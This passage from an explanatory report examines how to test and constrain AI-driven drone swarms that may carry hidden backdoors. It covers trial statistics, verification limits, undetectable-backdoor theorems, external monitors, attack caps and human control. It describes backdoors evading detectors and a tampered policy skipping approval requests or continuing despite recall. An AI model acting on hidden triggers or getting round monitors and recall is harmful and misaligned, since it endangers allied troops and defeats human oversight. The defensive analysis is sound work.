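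The team has to present the right trigger, or something close to it. Some of TrojAI's triggers worked only in one colour or one part of the image. As an example with invented numbers, if a trigger could be any of 50 objects in any of 10 colours and 20 positions, there would be 10,000 combinations, and 100 flights testing one each would cover 1% of them. A simulator can test many more, but only if it reproduces what the sensors would detect. The flights are more useful for testing triggers that scanners have reconstructed and signals an opponent could realistically produce near allied troops.

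Field trials are also needed because laboratory attacks can overstate the danger, since they often assume an attacker who knows the model exactly and can alter its input directly. One attack on a robot arm, described earlier, worked much less often on the physical machine than in most of its simulations. Laboratory tests can also understate the danger if they leave out the messages through which one drone's error might reach the others.

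DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, set up a programme called SABER to build a red team that can test military AI under more realistic conditions. The team is meant to test AI-enabled ground and air vehicles as complete systems, using physical, cyber and electronic-warfare methods as well as attacks on the models. SABER excludes large language models, so a language interface for commanding drones would need a separate assessment. The programme's existence doesn't show that any particular weapon is safe. Before relying on SABER's work, an assessor should ask how many trials were run, what the red team knew about the system, and whether it was looking for backdoors or only for ways to fool an untampered model.

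The red team's skill also needs testing. An independent group could plant harmless backdoors in some copies of the example group's models, such as one that makes a drone turn away from a decoy. The red team would examine those copies alongside clean ones, without knowing which were which. If it found eight of ten planted backdoors, its failure to find one in the real model would be some evidence that none exists, but if it found only one of the ten, the assessor should give that failure very little weight.

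## Knowing what tests and proofs can establish

Suppose the scans and the red team find nothing, and the example group then completes 3,000 trials near allied decoys without attacking one. The assessor can use statistics to judge fairly well what this record shows about ordinary errors, but statistics help very little with hidden triggers. Mathematical proof is an alternative, but so far it covers only narrow properties of mostly small networks.

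### What a run without failures shows

Let p be the chance of failure in one trial. If the trials are independent, the chance that all n succeed is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, 3,000 trials without a failure put the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at about 0.1%. The true rate may be much lower, but if it were above 0.1%, this many trials without a failure would be unlikely. A single failure in the 3,000 would raise the bound to about 0.16%.

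Forty drones flying 75 missions make 3,000 flights, but the flights aren't independent trials, because the drones share a model and see much the same scene. If their errors always occurred together, each mission would count as one trial, and the bound on the failure rate would be about 4%. The bound also applies only if the test conditions resemble the conditions of use. If engineers retrain the model afterwards, the count of trials strictly starts again from zero.

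### The scenes an enemy chooses

If one random scene in a million contains the trigger, the chance that 3,000 trials all miss it is 0.999999^3,000, or 99.7%. Testers would need about 3 million trials for a 95% chance of meeting it at least once. At ten minutes each, those trials would take 57 years of continuous testing. A simulator could run them faster, but it could reveal the trigger only if its scenes included it, and its programmers don't know what the trigger is.

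The 0.1% bound from the clean run still holds for the average failure rate. If the trigger appears in one scene in a million and works 90% of the time, the backdoor adds 0.00009 percentage points to that rate, about a thousandth of the bound. But an enemy can deliberately show the drones the trigger, and the failure rate in that scene is then 90%. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) makes the same point about a bank that buys a model for approving loans. Random checks can confirm the model's accuracy and still miss wrong answers on rare inputs.

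The assessor should keep two sets of trials separate. Trials on randomly chosen scenes measure ordinary errors. Trials on scenes chosen because an enemy might create them are better for finding triggers, but their results don't give a failure rate for normal use.

### What a formal proof covers

Formal verification mathematically proves that a network meets a condition for every input in a defined set, rather than testing a sample of inputs. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a yearly competition in which researchers compare their tools for this. Each problem consists of a network, a set of allowed inputs, a condition on the output and a time limit. The tool must either prove the condition or find an input that breaks it. Tools earn 10 points for a correct answer and lose 150 for a wrong one.

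A common condition is that small changes to an image don't change its label. For an image x with correct label y, the tool tries to prove that

g(x′) = y whenever |x′_i − x_i| ≤ ε for every i

where x_i is one colour value in the image and ε is the largest change allowed. Many tools work through the network layer by layer, calculating the highest and lowest value each unit could take. If the correct label still wins in the worst case, the condition holds. If the limits are too loose to settle the question, the tool splits the problem into smaller cases and tries again, and the number of cases can grow very quickly.

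The table gives the sizes of some networks set as problems in the 2026 competition. The tools did not necessarily solve these problems.

| Network's task | Parameters | Input values |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling a simplified quadrotor | 275 | 6 |
| Collision avoidance for aircraft | 13,000 | 5 |
| Classifying small images with a vision transformer | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 |
| Recognising traffic signs | 905,000–1.7 million | 2,700–12,000 |
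| Classifying larger images (VGGNet16) | 138 million | 150,000 |

The vision transformers show how much researchers simplify a problem to make it manageable. They were reduced to two or three layers and classify only about 60% of ordinary images correctly. The proof allows each colour value to change by 1/255 of its range, which a person would hardly notice. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, called neural-network verification an open problem, and the 2026 report repeats that judgement. One team's 2025 method handles larger networks better but gives only probabilistic guarantees.

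A proof of this kind doesn't rule out a painted sign as a trigger, because a sign changes a few pixels by far more than 1/255. The assessor could instead ask for a proof that the label stays the same whatever appears in a small square of the image. For a 5-by-5-pixel square in a 32-by-32 image, this would require checking 784 positions. The proof would apply to only one photograph, so a picture of the same vehicle from another angle would need a new one.

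Many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results, so an answer very close to the boundary can depend on the software that runs the network. If the drone carries a compressed version of the model, the proof should be about that version.

### Why "never attacks an ally" is hard to state

An assessor would most like to prove that g(x) is not "hostile" for any x in A, where A is the set of all camera images that show an ally. But nobody can write A down as a condition on pixel values. It would have to include allied vehicles in snow, behind trees, half out of the frame and with an unfamiliar object on the roof. An exact definition of A would already separate images of allies from all others, so there would be little need for a recognition model.

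A collision-avoidance network is easier to verify because its five inputs are quantities such as distance and speed, so engineers can state a safety rule in the same terms. Two problems in the 2026 competition try to make something similar possible for images. In one, a second network generates pictures of a vehicle ahead from its distance and four numbers that describe the surroundings, and the tool checks whether the predicted distance stays close to the true one. In the other, a generator produces the view from an aircraft moving along a taxiway. The proofs cover only pictures that the generator can produce, and a generator trained on ordinary scenes is unlikely to produce a trigger that its makers have never seen.

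In a coordination policy, a trigger made of movements unfolds over many steps, and the harm may depend on how all forty drones respond. Until 2026, the competition's standard format couldn't express a condition that used the same network more than once. The new version can, but the problems it expresses may still be too hard to solve.

The quadrotor problem is the closest to a drone, and it concerns stable flight. Its network has 275 parameters, and the proof relies on another small network that approximates how the aircraft moves in two dimensions. Verification at this scale could be useful for a small component that must obey a numerical rule, but it can't yet certify that a group of drones won't attack its allies.

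### The theorem on undetectable backdoors

Goldwasser and colleagues asked whether a dishonest company could train a model with a backdoor that no practical test would reveal. In their definition, the company keeps a secret key that lets it change any input slightly so that the model gives the opposite answer. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the tampered model from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing. "Efficient" means, roughly, that the algorithm's running time doesn't grow too quickly as the model gets larger.

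"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves two results with different scopes. One applies to any model but assumes that the tester can only run it, as with a sealed system. The proof also assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to calculate but hard to reverse. Most of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption. The backdoor responds only to inputs that carry a valid digital signature, which nobody can produce without the key. A tester who lacks the key can't realistically find a single input on which the tampered and original models differ, and seeing some triggered inputs doesn't help anyone make new ones. Someone who can examine the weights might still notice the signature check, because the construction isn't designed to hide it.

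The other result holds even when the tester has the weights and the training data, but it covers only networks with one hidden layer whose weights are set by a random number generator and stay fixed. The company follows the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. For one type of network, the proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve. Encryption designed to withstand quantum computers relies on similar problems. For the other type, the proof assumes that no efficient method can find a certain faint pattern in random data.

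A drone's recognition model has many layers, and training has changed its weights. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the result for testers who have the weights doesn't cover pretrained models, because those models' weights don't follow a known random distribution. Goldwasser and colleagues nevertheless conclude that "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible". That is a fair warning that no detector can catch every possible backdoor, but the TrojAI detectors did catch many actual ones.

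The signature backdoor also needs precise input values. A camera adds noise, so a painted object would probably be a poor way to deliver a signature, although Goldwasser and colleagues say error-correcting codes could make the method less fragile. A text message arrives exactly as its sender wrote it, so the theorem is a more immediate concern for a language interface than for a recognition model.

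### How later proofs change the picture

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extended the idea to networks with many layers. The first layer must compress the input using fixed random weights, the later layers must not stretch or shrink differences too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers within a limited range. Under these conditions, clean and tampered models are so similar statistically that even someone with unlimited computing power couldn't reliably tell them apart. The backdoor lets the key holder make large changes to an input that barely affect the model's output. That could hide something from a weapon, but it isn't the same as making the weapon classify an ally as hostile.

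They also report a weakness in the 2022 lattice-based construction. Someone without the key can efficiently fool the model at least as well as the key holder can, so the backdoor gives its owner no advantage. This is hardly comforting in a weapon, because it leaves the model open to evasion attacks by anyone.

*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) claims a formal guarantee of undetectability for modern image classifiers. In one of its tests, the tampered model labelled ships as trucks 93% of the time when the trigger was present, compared with 33% for a clean model. Accuracy on ordinary images fell from 94% to 91%, a drop that a buyer could notice only by comparing the model with an untampered version. Bogdanov and colleagues note that recent work on practical image classifiers uses different assumptions and weaker notions of undetectability than their own.

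There is also a result in the defender's favour. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers an attacker who can teach a model the rule for recognising a trigger only through the labels on poisoned examples. Because the model learns the rule from examples, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and obtain an approximate copy. If the rule is too hard for the defender to learn this way, the attacker's training will fail as well. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Kaneko found no backdoor that was both effective and impossible to reconstruct.

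The defender needs access to the model and examples in which the trigger is present, and may have no such examples until after an attack. Reconstructing the rule is also a different task from noticing that a backdoor exists. The proof doesn't cover an attacker who alters the weights directly, manipulates the random numbers, or designs the poisoned images themselves around a secret. It therefore applies more to a dishonest labeller than to the contractor that trains the model, which is another reason to check that contractor first.

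### Removing a backdoor without finding it

If detection can fail, a buyer might try to neutralise any backdoor without looking for it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to handwashing, which removes germs whether or not anyone can see them.

They start with an old method for correcting unreliable programs. Suppose a program adds numbers correctly except on a random 15% of inputs. To find x + y, the user picks a random number u, asks the program for x + u and y − u, and then asks it to add the two answers. All three calculations are correct about 61% of the time. If the user repeats this with new random numbers and takes the most common answer, errors become very rare. An attacker who has corrupted the answer for one particular pair x and y gains little, because the user never asks the program to add that pair directly.

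The same approach can work on a model if the correct outputs follow a simple mathematical pattern. When they lie close to a linear function, the defender can estimate the correct output for an input without needing the model's weights. The defender picks random points on a line through that input, queries the model at those points, and extrapolates from the results. Repeating this many times and taking the median removes the effect of a few corrupted outputs. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues have similar proofs for polynomial functions, and for yes-or-no functions that depend strongly on a limited number of input patterns.

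Recognising a vehicle isn't known to follow any such pattern. Even if it did, the basic linear method can guarantee an answer within a given margin only if the model's own answers are usually accurate to that margin divided by 20n, where n is the number of input values. For an image with 150,000 values, the model's usual error would have to be 3 million times smaller than the guaranteed margin. The method may suit a small component that estimates one quantity from a few sensor readings. The researchers call their results preliminary evidence for real-world models.

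The 2022 paper suggests adding random noise to each input and averaging the model's answers. This works against triggers that make only small changes, if the defender knows how small they are. An attacker who expects this defense can use a larger trigger or also corrupt the answers for all nearby inputs. Further training isn't dependable either. The same paper proves that a dishonest supplier can rebuild any network so that standard training leaves it unchanged. This is a more extreme version of the persistence seen in the fine-tuning experiments.

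A contract could include one of its suggestions, that the buyer supply the random numbers for training and the contractor prove that it used them and followed the agreed method. This would block backdoors that depend on rigged random numbers, but not those that come from poisoned data both sides had accepted. Generating the proof also takes much more computing than the training itself.

### Which failure rate would be acceptable

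No public standard appears to set an acceptable failure rate for autonomous weapons. One difficulty is that a single figure would have to cover very different machines. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, argue that criticism of one military system often doesn't apply to another. They distinguish weapons that finish an attack after losing contact with their operator, weapons that are autonomous throughout an engagement, and groups of weapons that act together. A buyer who knows the failure rate of a drone that follows a target selected by its operator still knows little about how often a group that selects its own targets will fail.

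Whether a weapon meets a safety limit also depends on the unit of measurement. Patriot's record in Iraq would have met a limit of one friendly aircraft shot down per 10,000 flights but failed a limit of one per 100 engagements. There were only 11 engagements, so even if each is treated as independent, the data are consistent with a true rate per engagement anywhere from about 2% to 52%. Wartime experience may therefore provide too little data to serve as a baseline.

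Comparing a new weapon with the one it would replace is more useful than demanding perfection. Suppose drones guided by operators attack an ally in one engagement in 1,000 (an invented figure). The example group's 3,000 clean trials, if independent, would be barely enough to support a claim that it is no worse. Showing that it was ten times better would take about 30,000 clean trials. The rates for the group and the operators would have to come from similar conditions, because a group tested in clear weather will look safer than operators who fought at night.

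A standard for the example group should limit mass failures as well as the average, because groups with the same average can differ greatly in their chance of a mass error. If the standard allowed ten or more drones to attack an ally in at most one encounter in 100,000, showing by testing that the group met it would take about 300,000 group trials without such an attack. No force is likely to fly that many, so most of the evidence would have to come from the design, including the use of separate models and checks outside them.

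Neither limit covers backdoors, because the failure rate of a weapon with a backdoor depends on what an enemy does. A standard for backdoors would have to state which attackers the weapon must withstand and what access they are assumed to have. For example, the attacker could be an image supplier who can alter 1% of the training data, or a contractor who controls the whole training process.

### Who is left to do the testing

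In the United States, the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees the testing of major weapons. Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered cuts to it on 27 May 2025. In his memo, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (Department of Defense, 2025), he cited an internal review that found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the deployment of weapons. DefenseScoop reported that he wanted troops to "get what they need faster". The order reduced the office from 94 staff to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader (Military Times, 2025), a cut of 51%. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that contractors supporting the office would also lose their jobs, and that Hegseth estimated savings of $300 million a year.

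The Pentagon's argument has some merit, because delaying a useful weapon can also lead to deaths, and repeating random trials does little to find a trigger. But Congress's auditors found in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) that the reorganisation reduced the test office's capacity for oversight, though it streamlined some processes. The remaining staff took on more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. In Rolling Stone's *Das Militär setzt verstärkt auf KI. Das gefährdet Zivilisten*, Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, argues against the cuts because testing lets a force correct faults under controlled conditions before they appear on the battlefield. The same article puts the Pentagon's 2026 budget request for autonomous weapons and systems at $13.4 billion. The estimated saving from the test office, which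 also oversees many other kinds of weapon, is about 2% of that.

GAO's findings make it harder to assume that someone in the office will ask whether 3,000 flights were 3,000 independent trials, or whether anyone searched for triggers. They don't show that any particular drone has had too little testing. In August 2026, the Office of Senator Warren (2026) pressed the Pentagon to publish unclassified versions of its test reports, while accepting that some findings must stay secret. To judge a claim that a group of drones had never attacked an ally in testing, outside experts would need to know at least the number of independent trials and how the testers chose the scenes.

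## Limiting damage with checks outside the model

The example group could pass every scan and trial and still carry a backdoor, so it needs limits that hold even when its models misbehave. Engineers usually address this kind of problem by letting a simple, separately verified component overrule a complex one. *Certified Control* (2021), a paper on self-driving cars, gives the Boeing 777 as an example. Its main flight controller is complex and highly optimised, but a second controller, based on the control laws of the older 747, keeps the aircraft within the limits of the earlier design.

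### How aviation overrules a complex controller

Aviation engineers call this approach run-time assurance. A monitor watches the system as it runs, a switching rule determines when the main controller loses control, and a safe fallback takes over. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how this saved a student F-16 pilot in May 2016. He passed out in a hard turn, and his aircraft fell more than 9,000 feet in under 10 seconds before the automatic ground-collision system levelled the wings and pulled up. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014.

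The switch has to happen while the fallback can still work. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour hasn't hit anything yet, but it can no longer stop in time. The F-16's monitor therefore predicts the path of the recovery manoeuvre and compares it with a map of the terrain, leaving a safety margin.

Its designers ranked doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot above preventing collisions. This order makes sense if, as one pilot said, a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. Soldiers would probably do the same with a weapon's monitor if it often blocked attacks they badly needed.

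Run-time assurance suits learned models because the monitor doesn't depend on how the main controller works. It can block a dangerous action whether the cause is a backdoor, a software bug or an unconscious pilot, and engineers don't have to verify it again each time the model changes. But ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), an industry standard developed with uncrewed aircraft in mind, shows that it protects only under conditions the designers have covered. Hobbs and colleagues add that the extra components can fail and give hackers more to attack. If one contractor supplies both the model and the monitor, an insider there might tamper with both.

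The F-16 system also has an easier task than a weapon's monitor would, because it can use a map of the ground, and no map shows where every allied soldier is. A monitor that looked for allies with the group's own recognition model would share that model's backdoor. The checks therefore have to rely on what simple code can measure, such as position, time, radio replies and the number of attacks under way.

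The approach is less mature for groups. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) used it in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* to prevent collisions in groups of simulated F-16s whose controllers sometimes gave unsafe commands. In April 2026, the U.S. Air Force was still asking companies for feasibility studies of run-time checks on teams of uncrewed aircraft, in a call for proposals titled *Runtime Assured Autonomy*. The call's suggested fallbacks include circling at a safe point while the software restarts, returning to base and, as a last resort, ditching. These are meant for design errors rather than sabotage. Restarting may clear an ordinary software fault, but it would not remove a backdoor from a model.

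### Limits on place and time

According to *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026), most run-time assurance concerns the safety of the vehicle itself. The paper extends the checks to high-level commands, including those that would take a car into a restricted region. The example group could use a similar rule to keep its drones at least 1 km from the allied unit, whatever their models recommend.

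A fixed-wing drone can't stop at the line. At 30 metres a second in a 45-degree bank, its turning radius is

r = v² / (g × tan 45°) = 30² / 9.8 ≈ 92 metres

If the monitor needs one second to react and the drone's position could be wrong by 20 metres (both invented figures), the drone must start turning about 140 metres before the line. A drone that set off towards the unit from 3 km away would turn back after about 62 seconds.

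This limit protects the unit whichever model is at fault. It doesn't protect allies or civilians in areas where the drones may attack, and it fails if the unit moves and nobody updates the boundary. If the drones carry missiles, the excluded area has to extend further by the missiles' range. The limit also makes the force somewhat less effective, because the drones can't pursue an enemy across the boundary, and an enemy who works out where the boundary is can shelter behind it.

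False satellite signals could bring a drone over the unit while its navigation shows it somewhere else. The ASTM standard therefore calls for a component that checks incoming data against independent measurements before passing it to the monitor. If the satellite position jumps 3 km while the motion sensors record 300 metres of flight, this component should reject the satellite position. A satellite position that drifted slowly away from the true one would be harder to detect.

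A time limit could disarm the group 20 minutes after launch. This would prevent any later attack, but the group would also miss targets that appear late. A drone could still attack the allied unit before the limit, since it needs only 100 seconds to reach it.

### Asking vehicles to identify themselves

The drones could use cooperative identification, sending coded radio queries like Patriot's IFF signals. Conventional software could then block attacks on any vehicle that replies correctly, even when the drone's recognition model labels it hostile. This works against backdoors, evasion attacks and ordinary errors. It also protects an enemy who has captured working equipment, until the force changes the codes.

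A missing reply is much less informative. The vehicle may be hostile, or it may be an ally with broken equipment, as the Tornado was. Suppose an area contains 100 allied vehicles and 20 enemy ones, and 90% of the allied vehicles reply. Then 30 vehicles are silent, and 10 of them are allied. If the enemy jams the replies, all 120 are silent, and five in six are allied. Silence alone should therefore never be enough to permit an attack.

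The force could detect some jamming with a test transmitter at a known place. If the drones stop receiving its replies, the monitor blocks all new attacks. This protects allies but lets an enemy halt the group with a jammer. A halted group is usually the better failure to accept near allied troops, though a commander might reasonably choose otherwise when they are far away.

Soldiers on foot and local partner forces may carry no compatible equipment, and civilians won't have any. The group can protect these people by staying out of their area, but only if someone knows where they are. Some equipped units may switch their sets off because an enemy could use their replies to locate them. Each query also delays the attack slightly.

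### Messages and second opinions

Message authentication adds to each message a code that only holders of a secret key can produce, and a sequence number lets drones reject old messages that an enemy has recorded and resent. Together they stop outsiders from forging target reports. A compromised drone with a valid key can still send false ones, so the group also needs a rule that no drone attacks on another's report alone. This rule slows attacks, because each drone has to find the target with its own sensors. The force must also replace the keys whenever an enemy captures a drone.

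A second drone's confirmation may add no protection if both drones use the same recognition model. Dividing the group between two models limits how many drones share a backdoor, as the earlier calculation showed. Alternatively, every drone could carry both models and attack only when both label the target hostile. Suppose a trigger makes the tampered model misidentify an ally as hostile 90% of the time, the other model makes the same mistake 1% of the time, and their errors are independent. Both models would then be wrong 0.9% of the time, and the expected number of attackers in a group of 40 drones would fall from 36 to 0.36.

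Requiring agreement also means missing more real enemies. If each model recognises 96% of them, both recognise about 92%. Running two models also takes more computing power on each drone. The benefit is smaller if the models' errors are related, and it could disappear if the contractor fine-tuned both from the same tampered pretrained model. Using different sensors would help keep the errors separate, since a thermal camera, for example, might not register a painted trigger.

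The US Air Force already buys software from more than one supplier for its Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed aircraft meant to work with crewed fighters. The Air Force's *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem* names RTX Collins and Shield AI. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Working with Collins, Shield AI to Build Autonomy Software*, Collins's software controlled a YFQ-42A for more than four hours while an operator gave it commands. Shield AI says its software is on the YFQ-44A, according to Taylor (2026) in *Mission autonomy software from Shield AI to support U.S. Air Force*.

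The U.S. Air Force presents this as a way to avoid dependence on one vendor, not as a defence against tampering. It may still help protect against tampering if the two suppliers don't share training data.

### A cap on simultaneous attacks

In the worst case calculated earlier, a trigger sends 36 drones at the allied unit. A separate controller could reduce the number that arrive together by issuing permits, without which a drone can't arm its weapon. Suppose at most c drones can hold a permit at once, each attack takes 100 seconds, and a permit becomes available again when the attack ends. The time needed for all 36 attacks is then

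T = ⌈36 / c⌉ × 100 seconds

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The same cap slows the group's response to a real enemy. The last column of the table assumes that 36 enemy vehicles will reach an allied position in five minutes and that the group sends one drone at each.

| Cap | Drones attacking the ally at once | Time for all 36 attacks | Attacks on the real enemy within 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36 | 1 min 40 s | 36 |
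| 12 | 12 | 5 min | 36 |
| 8 | 8 | 8 min 20 s | 24 |
| 4 | 4 | 15 min | 12 |
| 2 | 2 | 30 min | 6 |

A cap of four drones attacking at once reduces the worst case from 36 attackers to four, provided someone halts the group before the next four arrive 100 seconds later. If nobody does, the cap only spreads the 36 attacks over 15 minutes. Against the real enemy, the same cap lets 24 of the 36 vehicles reach the allied position untouched. With a cap of 12, the drones can attack all 36 vehicles in time, though the last attacks land just as the enemy arrives. However, 12 drones could still destroy much of an allied unit. Raising the cap during a mass attack would restore the group's full strength, but an enemy could choose that moment to show the trigger.

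The cap does almost nothing about ordinary errors if they are independent. At the 1% error rate assumed earlier, more than four drones would misidentify the allied unit together in only about one encounter in 20,000. A cap is worth its drawbacks mainly when the drones share errors.

Jamming could cut the drones off from the controller and leave them without permits. If each drone can instead start an attack only during its own fixed time slot, the cap holds without permits or radio contact, but a slot goes unused whenever its drone has no target.

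### Watching a policy for signs of a backdoor

The limits so far take no account of what happens inside the models. BehaviorGuard instead looks for traces of a backdoor in a policy's choices. Yu and colleagues found that backdoored policies spread their probabilities over the available actions differently from clean ones, even when the trigger is absent. At each time step t, BehaviorGuard calculates a drift score:

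drift_t = ½ × Σ_k ((p_tk − μ_k) / σ_k)²

Here p_tk is the probability that the policy gives to action k, and μ_k and σ_k are the average and standard deviation of that probability in clean runs. If the score stays above a threshold for five steps in a row, BehaviorGuard starts to intervene. Half the time, it replaces the policy's action with the most common action at the same point in clean runs. In a cooperative team, it can correct every member's actions, since one compromised agent may already have misled the others.

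Yu and colleagues tested BehaviorGuard on four Atari games, three contests between simulated opponents, and cooperative teams trained with the QMIX and COMA methods. The table shows win rates for the contests and teams.

| Test | No trigger, no defence | Trigger, no defence | Trigger, with BehaviorGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| QMIX team | 99.1% | 21.9% | 96.9% |
| COMA team | 95.1% | 35.7% | 94.2% |
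| You-Shall-Not-Pass | 48.7% | 18.3% | 47.8% |
| Sumo | 33.0% | 15.9% | 36.6% |
| Run-to-Goal | 49.9% | 18.8% | 49.7% |

When the trigger was absent, BehaviorGuard changed these win rates by at most 2.3 percentage points. It also recovered about 95% of the performance that cooperative teams lost to a backdoor similar to the one in *BLAST*, whose trigger is a sequence of movements. The next-best method, SHINE, which reconstructs the trigger and retrains the policy, recovered 84%. In the Atari tests, BehaviorGuard modestly increased the games' running time, by about 18%.

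In the three contests, BehaviorGuard detected 88% to 92% of the episodes in which the trigger appeared, with the false-alarm rate set at 1%. Yu and colleagues don't give the equivalent figure for cooperative teams. If each drone in the example group had its own detector, and each detector independently raised a false alarm on 1% of missions, about a third of missions would have at least one false alarm.

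Games start similarly each time, so the most common action at step 40 is a sensible replacement. On a real mission that action could be wrong, and circling at a safe point would be a better fallback. A weapon's monitor would also have to block every suspect attack, not half of them. BehaviorGuard monitors only the policy, so it could miss a backdoor in the recognition model. If that model wrongly labels an ally "hostile", the policy may attack the ally while behaving exactly as it does in clean runs.

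BehaviorGuard also needs reliable records of clean behaviour, and new ones when the policy or its opponents change. Yu and colleagues have not tested it against attackers who train their backdoors to keep the drift score low. In the umbrella experiments, this kind of training made one detector nearly useless. BehaviorGuard may be a useful extra alarm, but the geographic limit and the cap shouldn't depend on it.

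### After a suspected trigger

If a drone turns towards an ally without an obvious reason, every drone with the same models should stop attacking and switch to its fallback until a person has assessed the problem. Hobbs and colleagues call a monitor that holds the fallback like this "latched". An unlatched monitor would return control to the models as soon as the drone was clear of the allied unit, and the drone might attack again.

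Technicians should copy the evidence before anyone restarts a drone, because a restart could erase it. They need the camera recordings, messages, positions, model hashes and the monitor's log, with matching timestamps. Hitting a target destroys the drone's recordings, so each drone should send a short record to the operator or another drone during the flight, if the link allows.

The force should then withdraw the suspect models from every unit that uses them and keep a sealed copy for analysis. It should also not use the incident's recordings for field retraining, since they may contain the trigger and the wrong label. If no separate model is available, people may have to fly the drones by hand with the recognition model switched off.

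Investigators can start with forged commands and false navigation signals, the quickest causes to check. If neither explains the incident, they can remove one object or message at a time from the recordings and compare how the suspect model and an independently trained one respond. If the suspect model's error disappears with a particular object and returns when investigators add that object to unrelated scenes, the object may be a trigger, or it may expose an ordinary weakness. A coordination policy is harder to test because each drone's movement changes what the others detect. Investigators would have to replay the whole sequence for the whole group in a simulator.

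A few weeks of normal flights don't justify returning the model to service, because the enemy may not have shown the trigger again. If the cause was an ordinary fault, engineers can correct it and test the group as usual. If investigators find a backdoor or can't rule one out, the force should replace the model. It should also find out how the tampering happened, or the replacement may be compromised in the same way. The new model could begin with a low cap, far from allied units. Before the group flies near allies again, testers should plant a harmless backdoor in a copy of the model, show the drones its trigger near an allied decoy, and confirm that the monitor turns them back.

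## Deciding what the human controls, and checking that the control is real

A monitor can automatically turn a drone away from an allied unit, but people still decide where to set the boundaries, when to lift them and whether to allow a particular attack. The example group's operator has the right to refuse any attack, but whether a refusal would save the allied unit depends on what the operator can see, how many drones need checking and whether the refusal reaches them in time.

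*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This general account isn't about weapons but fits them well. Control requires a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, and enough capacity to deal with obstacles. The loop breaks if the sensing is distorted or the intervention comes at the wrong time. A triggered attack could cause both failures for the example group's operator, since the display would show an ally as an enemy and the drones might arrive before the operator had checked them all.

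### Where a person can step in

Some of the decisions that help most against a backdoor come long before a drone finds a target.

| Point of control | Who acts, and when | Would it stop a triggered attack? |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Engineers and buyers, before fielding | Yes, if they keep the backdoor out or build limits that work without the model |
| Mission and area | The commander, before launch | Yes, if no ally is within reach or separate software enforces the boundary |
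| Approval of each target | The operator, before each attack | Only if the weapon can't arm without approval and the operator has independent evidence |
| Supervision with a veto | The operator, during the attack | Only for the attacks that the operator checks in time |
| Recall | The operator or commander, while the link works | Yes, if the command arrives in time and conventional software carries it out |

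A commander can help protect allies from a hidden trigger without knowing it exists, by keeping the drones far from them. If the nearest allied unit is 20 km away instead of 3 km, a drone that turns towards it needs about 11 minutes to get there. Wood and colleagues write that whether a use is permissible usually depends more on its context and limits than on the system itself. This also applies to backdoors, because the same tampered model is far more dangerous beside an allied column than over an empty sea.

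If a drone finishes attacks by itself, human approval can come too early to help, because a trigger that appears afterward could still switch the drone's tracker to an allied vehicle. A veto can stop that attack, but only if someone is watching that drone and the link still works.

Approval and recall also depend on which software carries them out. A backdoor in the learned coordination policy could make it skip the approval request if the policy controls when requests are sent, or continue despite a recall if the policy processes that command. The conventional arming logic should therefore prevent the weapon from being armed without approval, and a recall should go straight to the flight controller.

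### What the operator can actually see

Suppose the operator sees only the recognition model's label. Using the same invented figures as before, the model recognises 96% of enemy vehicles and mislabels 1% of allied ones as hostile. If the drones meet equal numbers of each, the share of "hostile" labels that are correct is

0.96 / (0.96 + 0.01) ≈ 99%

An operator who learns to trust such a label is being reasonable. Now suppose every allied vehicle appears with a trigger that works 90% of the time, and the labels for enemy vehicles don't change. The share falls to

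0.96 / (0.96 + 0.90) ≈ 52%

The label is now little better than a coin toss, but it looks the same on the screen. An operator who sees only the compromised model's output has no independent evidence to check it against. Requiring their approval delays the decision and gives others someone to blame, but it adds no information. A confidence score doesn't help, because it comes from the same model.

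Asking the system for an explanation may not help either. Wood and colleagues describe MetaConstellation, a product of the software company Palantir that combines data from satellites, radars and other sensors. Palantir says users can ask it questions in plain English to clarify its outputs. But if the answers rely on a recognition model's labels, a wrong label will also produce a wrong explanation. Nothing suggests that MetaConstellation has a backdoor, but the same problem would affect any set of screens that draw on one model.

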